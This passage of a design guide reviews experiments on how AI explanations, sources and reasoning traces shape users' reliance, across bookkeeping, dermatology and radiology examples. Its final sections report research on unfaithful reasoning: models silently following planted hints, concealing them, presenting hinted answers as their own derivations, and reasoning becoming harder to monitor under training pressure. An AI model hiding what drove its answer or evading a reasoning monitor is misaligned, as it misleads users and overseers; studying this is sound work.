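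In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of the questions incorrectly. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Participants never learned whether Theta's answers were right.

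| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants also rated the justification in explanations without sources almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51).

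People agreed with the bare wrong answers more than with the bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The experiment therefore probably makes over-reliance look worse than it would be on ordinary questions. The best content also depends on how reliable the copilot is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 74% with explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Real users would probably adjust to a better assistant, but a designer can't apply the ranking from a test where the assistant was right 50% of the time to a product that is usually right.

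Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that difference may be because careful people click more. Those who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may not have found the relevant sentence. A link to the line in the register that names the firm would save the bookkeeper from searching a whole page.

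Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may make people less inclined to open them. They also cite an evaluation that found search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Designers can't expect a copilot with broken or irrelevant links to produce the benefits seen in this experiment.

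Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. One from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

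This result rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't vary the contradictions experimentally, so the answers that contained them may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Still, it gives designers a reason to keep specific figures in an explanation. If the copilot had left out the two population figures to shorten its answer, nobody could have spotted the error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also suggest highlighting contradictions for users, though software that finds one should first try to correct the answer.

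### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and products often show users a summary of it. How the trace affects the reader is a separate question from whether it matches how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with other content in a setting where users couldn't easily check the answer themselves.

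In one study, researchers gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the third a summary of the trace, the fourth an explanation of why the answer was right, and the fifth arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the explanations for the last two groups after R1 had answered.

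Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of answers a participant judged correct that were in fact wrong.

| What participants saw | False trust | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
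| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation reduced it. These results contradict the paper's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants who knew too little to judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it means the explanations helped those people.

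The share of wrong answers that people accepted gives the claim a little more support. It rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations, but hardly changed with traces and fell with summaries.

They also conclude that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. One simple measure of that ability is the share of right answers people accepted minus the share of wrong ones they accepted. The difference was 6 points with the answer alone, 15 with summaries, 16 with one-sided explanations, and 21 with either traces or two-sided explanations. Traces therefore did as well as two-sided explanations on this measure, and the two groups' judgements were equally accurate, though people with traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

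The better choice depends on how much harm each error does and how often the copilot is right. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 invoices and the bookkeeper accepts proposals at the rates in the table. With the two-sided explanation, she would accept 0.7 fewer wrong proposals than with the trace, but reject about 6.6 more right ones. The two-sided explanation would be worth using only if accepting a wrong proposal did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a tax fraud or a missed tumour, but probably not of most invoices.

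The experiment doesn't establish which content is best, because all of these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is well within that margin. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results. The rise in accepted right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% with traces would be just large enough to distinguish from chance if it were the only comparison, but it is one of many.

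Participants in the study said whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They judged the answer correct 87% of the time when the trace had helped and 36% of the time when it hadn't. The reported figures imply that the answers were actually correct about 55% and 44% of the time, respectively. Participants were right to be more suspicious when a trace didn't help them, but they greatly overestimated how well a trace's helpfulness predicted a correct answer.

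The one-sided explanations were the most popular, with 83% of responses calling them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for traces. But a different model wrote them after the answer was produced, under instructions to explain why the answer was correct. People also accepted wrong answers most often with these explanations, so popularity would have been a poor basis for choosing content.

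Two-sided explanations may also suit some users better than others. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer judged correctly 61.5% of the time with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. The second comparison probably rests on few cases, but an expert who already knows the answer may gain nothing from an argument against it.

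The usefulness of a counter-argument also depends heavily on how specific it is. In one problem, the model calculated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule or got a sign wrong, but it didn't identify any such mistake. A reader could say the same of almost any calculation. For the boiler invoice, "the address may be wrong" would be equally useless. If the explanation said "there may be a flat above this shop", the bookkeeper would know exactly what to find out.

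For that invoice, a designer might have the copilot write "Business, not household, because a firm is registered at this address", with a link to the line in the register. If its records suggest someone lives above the shop, it can add "Check whether the boiler heats the flat upstairs". It should leave this warning out when it has no particular reason for doubt, because a bookkeeper who sees warnings on every invoice will soon stop reading them.

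## Setting the depth and format for novices and experts

The explanation "Business, not household, because a firm is registered at this address" leaves out the tax rule that connects the address to the category. A bookkeeper with 20 years' experience knows the rule, but a trainee doesn't, so he can't tell why the address matters. Adding the rule would help the trainee but give the bookkeeper an extra sentence to read on every invoice.

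### Why guidance that helps novices can hinder experts

Education researchers explain the difference through cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, which can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once. The trainee has to keep track of the address, the register entry, the tax rule and the two categories, whereas the bookkeeper recognises them together as one familiar case. Reading an explanation also takes up working memory. The effort is worthwhile when the explanation tells the reader something she doesn't know. If the bookkeeper already knows it, she still has to read it and match it against what she knows, which leaves less attention for the invoice.

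Guidance that improves novices' performance can make experts' performance worse, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In a set of experiments from 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied electrical trainees who were learning from circuit diagrams, either alone or with written explanations placed next to the relevant parts. Beginners did better with the explanations and could make little sense of the bare diagrams. This advantage shrank as the trainees learned more, and after intensive training those with the bare diagrams did better.

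The effect may not carry over to copilots, because Kalyuga and his colleagues measured learning from teaching materials, which are normally correct. A copilot's explanation may be wrong, and a detail that an expert would find redundant in a textbook may be the one that exposes the error.

Before shortening anything, the designer also has to find out what the user knows about the copilot as well as the subject.

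### Four formats for laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested the same four formats on people with very different amounts of medical knowledge.

After reading a short guide to the warning signs, the 623 laypeople each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI gave its own verdict on each photograph and was right for ten of the 12. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

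Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw the prediction with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. A separate model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V that model's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reasons for it. They used one prompt for lay readers and another for doctors.

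The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people gained or lost with the AI's help. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis on their list.

| Format | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
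| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Written explanations gave laypeople the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Neither differed significantly from the result with the prediction alone. But the gap between them was 11.3 points wider with written explanations (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6), so the explanations did make laypeople's results depend more on whether the AI was right.

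On accuracy alone, laypeople still did better with the text than with the bare prediction. Per 100 images, they gained about 4 right answers where the AI was right and lost about 1 where it was wrong. If people reacted to other AIs in the same way, the text would raise accuracy overall whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

The case against it depends on how harmful the errors are. AI help improved laypeople's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but only half a point on melanomas, so the benefit was mostly fewer false alarms. If some of the extra errors are missed melanomas, avoiding four false alarms may not make up for one of them.

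Laypeople also had trouble judging the text itself. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, laypeople still gained roughly ten points more from text than from heat maps or similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The explanations seldom contained invented symptoms. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half didn't match the other. Participants had just read that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the explanation gave them a familiar reason to accept a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. It told the model to list only signs it was certain of and didn't ask for evidence against the diagnosis.

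### How well the doctors resisted wrong advice

The order is almost reversed in the physicians' column, with the bare prediction at the top and written explanations at the bottom. The differences between formats were not significant, so this apparent expertise reversal could be due to chance. Written explanations helped physicians 8.1 points less than the bare prediction did, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more.

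Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors, but the experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. Without AI, only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. If a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her accuracy would stay the same, just as if she had spotted the AI's mistake.

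The physicians also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. With its help, they got about 33% of their first diagnoses right, but copying the AI would have gotten them about 79%. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases, so they may often have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. This is under-reliance, though it was understandable because they were unfamiliar with the AI.

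Written explanations did have one advantage, in that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This can help doctors decide which patients to refer, because the diagnoses they are less sure of are more likely to be wrong.

Laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

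That is plausible, but one of the measures behind it is crude. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got some images right when the AI was right and none right when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss two images in a row that the AI got wrong 78% of the time, and could therefore count as deferential.

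The same problem affects another finding. Deferential laypeople were less accurate than the rest before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate people are also more likely, even without advice, to misjudge the images the AI got wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before giving their first answer, then reconsidered each image with the advice hidden. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of participants who answered first and then saw the advice. Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The deferential share was 8.4 points higher among laypeople on average, and 19 points higher among physicians with written explanations. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the data don't support the warning in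 Columbia's article that the order "turned out to matter almost as much" as expertise.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Specialists did better with longer explanations in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, each typed diagnoses for 20 real cases. Every case had a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI scan.

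One group worked without AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4 in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. In the table, the ranges cover advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect ones. For the ranked list, "advice" means the first entry.

| Format | Average length | Advice correct | Gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
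|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval for the gain 5.3 to 19.2). It also beat the plain-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked-list group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3).

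The ranked list did badly because radiologists often went along with a wrong first entry. One case shows how this can happen. A woman had a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The cause was a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma. None of the list's five comments mentioned the blindness, which the step-by-step version cited as a sign of a long-standing eye disease, such as melanoma.

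Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Designers could counter this by having the copilot point out any findings that none of the five explains. In this case, that would have drawn attention to the blindness.

They also argue that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists detect errors in the advice, but the data on how often radiologists followed it don't really support this. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasons, much the same as with the plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the reasons contained a mistake, they followed the advice 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasons were sound, so there is no sign that they checked the reasons closely. The step-by-step format mainly made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

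The bigger problem is that the advice itself differed between formats, because each prompt produced its own diagnoses. The step-by-step prompt happened to produce the best ones. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, one more than the plain prompt and three more than the first entries on the ranked list. One more correct case in 20 could raise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, and three more could raise it by up to 15, so better advice could account for much of the advantage over the plain diagnosis and all of the advantage over the list. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice has the same weakness, because the list was wrong on cases where the other formats were right, and its mistakes there may have been more tempting.

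Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with conflicting results. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where advice could make the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. Still, it is the fairer way to measure the effect of the format alone.

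The experiment showed no sign of expertise reversal. On cases from their own subspecialty, radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 13 points more accurate than those without AI. Those given only the diagnosis were about 8 points more accurate, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Results were also broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience. But all the participants were trained radiologists, so the experiment couldn't show whether novices would need something different.

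### What could reconcile the two experiments

Written explanations helped doctors least in one experiment and most in the other, but differences in the quality of the advice explain much of this conflict. Xu and colleagues kept the diagnosis the same and varied only what accompanied it, whereas Spitzer and colleagues changed the diagnosis along with the format. When the advice was equally good, neither experiment found a significant difference between formats among doctors.

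The margins of error also overlap. For physicians reading about skin diseases, the effect of text compared with a bare prediction could be anything from a 20.7-point loss to a 4.4-point gain. For radiologists, step-by-step reasons could have added between 0.3 and 14.2 points to the plain diagnosis. A benefit of two or three points fits both ranges. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, who were also working in their own field, gained 2.8 points from explanations.

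If the difference is real, it may come from what the explanations contained. GPT-4V described the skin photographs in a few bullet points about visible signs, which a doctor could see for herself. The radiologists got an argument connecting the scan with the patient's history, and they might have missed one of those connections without it.

The readers' knowledge of the task probably matters too. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan. The primary care physicians had years of medical training but were close to beginners at this task and rarely knew the answer, so a designer who set the depth by job title would have misjudged them. The name of a disease may have been the most useful thing the AI could give them, because a doctor who reads "Lyme disease" may then recognise the rash without further help.

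One answer with reasons tied to specific findings seems a sensible default for professionals working in their own field. The evidence for this is modest, but stronger than the evidence against it. The case for giving laypeople the same kind of text is weaker, because they can't easily tell a good reason from one that only sounds good.

### Layered explanations

A product often has both novice and expert users, and the same person may be an expert on one case and a novice on the next. Layered explanations try to serve both by showing everyone a short explanation first and giving more detail on request. The bookkeeper can stop after the line about the address, while the trainee can open the tax rule.

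Xu and colleagues propose a copilot for clinicians that gives a brief reason in routine cases. When the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's, it shows more, such as similar cases or features that conflict with the diagnosis. They haven't tested this design.

Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first is a form of cognitive forcing, so designers would need a good reason to require it for every case. An expert who is more accurate than the copilot should usually keep her own answer when they disagree, so a second layer that only added arguments for the copilot's answer would usually support a wrong diagnosis. The layer should show the evidence that best distinguishes the two diagnoses, including evidence for hers.

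The extra layer should probably be short as well. The eye-tracking experiment with dermatologists found signs of higher cognitive load when they disagreed with the AI, so a screen full of extra evidence would appear when they had the least attention to spare. The layer also can't help when the clinician and the copilot make the same mistake, because it opens only when they disagree.

Many people will never look past the first layer. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never opened a source. Novices may be even less likely to open a layer they need, since people tend to overestimate their understanding. Any fact that could change the decision therefore belongs in the first layer. For the boiler, that includes the possibility of a flat above the shop.

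For the public, Xu and colleagues suggest less narrative formats, such as similar photographs, because these encourage people to compare cases instead of simply accepting the AI's answer. Their results give only limited support for this. When the AI was wrong, similar photographs did less damage than text but more than the prediction alone. All the photographs had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer, so people couldn't compare it with an alternative. A fairer display would put labelled melanomas next to labelled harmless moles.

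Zewe also reports a suggestion that users name a diagnosis first and then see other conditions to consider. Ranked lists worked poorly for the radiologists, but an unranked list shown after the user's own answer might work differently.

### Explanations that a language model tailors

Layered explanations let readers choose the depth. A language model could instead tailor the explanation to each reader, and designers can ask for this with a single line in a prompt. So far there is more evidence that people like these tailored explanations than that they learn or decide better with them.

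Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, built a system called COMPASS that explains work plans, such as how robots and a human worker will share the jobs on a building site. It chooses the level of detail, tone and layout, and writes these into the prompt. It bases these choices on the user's profile, the explanations similar users have accepted or rejected, and an estimate of the user's attention and understanding. In one scripted scenario, an AI expert gets a long technical explanation during the day and a few bullet points in the evening, when the system assumes she is tired.

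The researchers showed explanations to 32 people and then produced new versions to suit each person's stated preferences. Ratings rose among the 13 non-experts and the 15 AI experts. They fell among the four experts in finance and management, but that group is too small to support any conclusion.

Specifying a level of detail in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the explanation will have it. Of the 19 people who saw an explanation written "in high detail", 12 described it as a summary.

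COMPASS learns from whether users accept its explanations, which is risky for a copilot that gives advice. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people found one-sided explanations the most helpful, but also accepted wrong answers most often when given them. A system that learned from acceptance could therefore come to favour one-sided explanations. Vázquez and colleagues asked participants for ratings and impressions, so their study can't show whether this would happen.

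Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) did measure learning in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They wanted to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly, because it rules out about half of them whatever the result. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four removes 1 bit of uncertainty on average, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven removes only 0.54.

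A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models then turned it into plain English, with instructions to write for people without a technical background. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred these explanations to ones from a simpler prompt. In two other subject areas, they preferred explanations produced by the same method to templates written by people.

In the trial, 40 people practised with feedback alone, 62 also got the model-written explanations, and 42 got short explanations by human experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks, even though judges had rated the model-written explanations highly.

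Ai and colleagues looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt. On the circuits, those given the short expert text clearly outperformed both those given feedback alone and those given the model's longer text. This partly fits the expertise reversal effect, since the stronger starters did best with less to read. But the effect also predicts that the longer text would help the weaker starters, and it didn't. The result is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and a single attempt is a rough measure of ability, so it needs further study.

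The judges also gave high scores to some explanations that contained a critical error, and the researchers had to remove these by hand before the trial. A product that generates a new explanation for every user can't rely on manual checks.

Users' own ratings may not be a better guide. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues rated all the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the format.

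### One piece of advice for three readers

The following example is invented, and nobody has tested its wording. A copilot has a photograph of a mole and a note from the patient saying that the mole has grown over three months. The copilot recommends an examination for possible melanoma.

| Reader | What the copilot shows first | What it shows on request |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | "Ask a doctor to look at this mole within two weeks. You said it has grown, and that is reason enough to go. A photo can't settle whether it is cancer. If you have an older photo of the mole, take it with you." | What the doctor may do, and questions to ask |
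| General practitioner | "Refer urgently for possible melanoma. For: reported growth over three months, two shades of brown, uneven left edge. Against: no earlier photo confirms the growth. Examine the edge and colour closely, and compare the patient's other moles." | Labelled photographs of melanomas and of harmless moles that look like them |
| Specialist | "Possible melanoma. Main alternative: dysplastic naevus. Asymmetric pigment, irregular left border. Based on an ordinary photo without dermoscopy." | Features for and against each diagnosis, and the copilot's record on ordinary photos |

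The recommendation to have someone examine the mole is the same for all three. The layperson's version relies on growth, which she can check against her own photographs. It leaves out the uneven edge because she would find that hard to judge and might take it as proof. It also follows Xu's suggestion, in the article by Columbia DBMI, that an AI for patients should prepare them to talk with a doctor instead of sending them in with a verdict.

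The general practitioner gets signs she can check during the appointment, along with the main weakness in the evidence. The specialist gets the shortest version because she already knows why an irregular border matters. Its last sentence states that the copilot had no magnified view of the mole (dermoscopy), which she couldn't know from her training.

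## Checking that the stated reasons are the real reasons

All three readers of the mole advice would assume that the copilot's stated reasons led to its recommendation. A language model can write equally good reasons for a recommendation it reached some other way, so a designer has to test that assumption.

Suppose the bookkeeper types "probably business" in the notes field of the boiler invoice and then asks for a category. The copilot proposes the business category because a firm is registered at the address. The registration is current and the copilot has the tax rule right, so she accepts. But if she had typed "probably household", the copilot would have proposed the household category and mentioned the flat upstairs. The explanation didn't mention that her own guess had decided the answer.

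Every statement in that explanation is true. The explanation is plausible, meaning it sounds convincing, but it isn't faithful, because it misreports what produced the answer. She can judge whether it is plausible by reading it, but to judge whether it is faithful, someone has to find out what the copilot would have answered if the input had been different.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test, a tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the tester checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. This test has four possible results for the bookkeeper's note.

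| | Explanation mentions the note | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The note changes the answer | Faithful about the note, though the copilot is too easily swayed | Unfaithful |
| The note doesn't change the answer | Overstates the note's influence | No sign of a problem |

The tester can also remove the fact the copilot gave as its reason. If the copilot still proposes the business category without the register entry, the entry wasn't necessary for the answer. It may still have contributed, since two facts can each be enough on their own.

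In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted hints and found that language models often answered according to a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning by adding mistakes or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, that reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Models varied widely in how much they depended on their reasoning, and larger models' reasoning seemed less faithful to how they reached their answers.

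In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint on models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed a hint they had used in well under 20% of cases. This figure is rough because the rate varied between models and hints. Training that rewarded correct final answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

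### What newer models disclose

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they picked 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They then added to the prompt a block of background data that pointed to a wrong answer.

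A simple hint gave the letter of the wrong answer. A complex hint gave a calculation that led to it, such as (X + D) mod 4, with A counting as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26, and dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. To measure unfaithfulness, Dhoot and colleagues used

Δ = share of questions where the model silently followed the hint − share where it chose the same answer without a hint

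With simple hints, Δ was above zero for every model, from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. So on 100 questions that GPT-5.5 could usually answer, a planted letter would silently lead it to about 38 more wrong answers.

With complex hints, Δ fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always disclosed them. This is probably because most models had to write out the calculation to follow the hint, which revealed what they were doing. Models may also be less inclined to follow a hint once they reason about it explicitly. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

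This is less reassuring for copilot designers than for people watching for elaborate misbehaviour. A model can use a user's guess, a supplier's name or the category of the previous invoice without any calculation, so each works like a simple hint. Explanations are therefore most likely to omit these everyday influences on the advice.

How often a model follows hints is also separate from how often it discloses them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was about average at disclosing them. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but concealed them the most. A designer should record both rates, since a fix for one may not change the other.

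Models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently, but they are getting better at working silently. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hint that one model can use only by writing out its working may be simple enough for its successor to use silently.

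A model may write some of its reasoning after it has already made its decision. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. The probes' predictions, made before the model had written a word, were as accurate as those another language model made after reading the whole trace.

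Most of these tests examine the reasoning trace, but a copilot's users may see only a summary of it or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. Designers should run these tests on whatever text the users will see.

### Why approval can reward convincing errors

Developers train language models partly on people's approval. Raters compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works well when raters can tell which response is right. When they can't, a model can earn approval by getting more answers right or by making its errors harder to notice. If raters approve every right answer and every error they miss,

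approval = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is the share of answers that are right and q is the chance that a rater catches a wrong one. With p at 80% and q at 50%, raters approve 90% of answers. Raising accuracy to 90% would lift approval to 95%. But so would more persuasive writing that cut q to 25% and left accuracy at 80%. The reward is the same in both cases, and persuasive writing may be the easier thing to learn. Nobody needs to intend this.

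Dhoot and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from OLMo-3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After training on example responses, the model followed simple hints on 19% of questions and concealed that it had done so in 43% of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint pointed to a different one, and openly switched to the hinted answer. In one trace it wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why".

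The next stage trained the model on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. The model then followed hints on only 15% of questions, but concealed that it had done so in 57% of those cases. In the traces that Dhoot and colleagues read, it tended to look for a new derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. Most readers would probably find that more convincing than the earlier version's "I'm not sure why", although the earlier version was the faithful one.

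The study covers one family of models and doesn't test approval by human raters. The share of all questions on which OLMo-3 followed a hint without saying so also barely changed, at roughly 8% to 9%, because it followed fewer hints overall but disclosed a smaller share of the ones it followed.

Punishing bad reasoning can have a similar effect. In 2025 work cited by Dhoot et al., Bowen Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning harder to understand without stopping the bad behaviour.

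### Explanations that don't fit the advice

An explanation can also get its facts wrong, or support a different answer from the one the AI gave. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) studied how such explanations affect users. In the study, 136 people tried to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. A short test beforehand classed 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts.

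Some participants got a written description of the bird, and others got the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data, without species names. The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI named, even if that species was wrong. An incorrect description might mention a grey head on a species that doesn't have one. An incorrect set of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

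The AI was right about 6 of the 12 birds. Its explanations were incorrect for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

Photographs that clashed with the AI's answer helped experts reject wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, experts who had first answered correctly kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs clashed with the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they matched it. Seeing three similar birds of the species the AI had wrongly named apparently made its answer look well supported. Written descriptions didn't have this effect.

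Non-experts had little knowledge to fall back on, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate overall.

| What non-experts saw | Accuracy with correct explanations | Accuracy with incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Much of the harm from the photographs came when the AI was right, because non-experts who saw photographs that didn't fit were less likely to switch to its correct answer.

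The experts' doubts were reasonable, but they couldn't help participants judge whether the AI was right, because the experiment paired incorrect explanations equally often with right and wrong advice. In a real product, a clash between the explanation and the answer might be informative. If a copilot's explanations fail to fit its answers mostly when the answers are wrong, a clash is a useful warning and the software should point it out. If they fail equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, clashes will just make users reject good advice. A designer can find out which is the case by checking a few hundred past answers and their explanations.

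### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so it might reveal reasons that the model's own account leaves out. Until recently its results were charts and graphs that only specialists could read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that expresses the results in sentences.

A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The tool uses two more copies of the model. One translates an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that this is possible only if the text captures what the activation contained.

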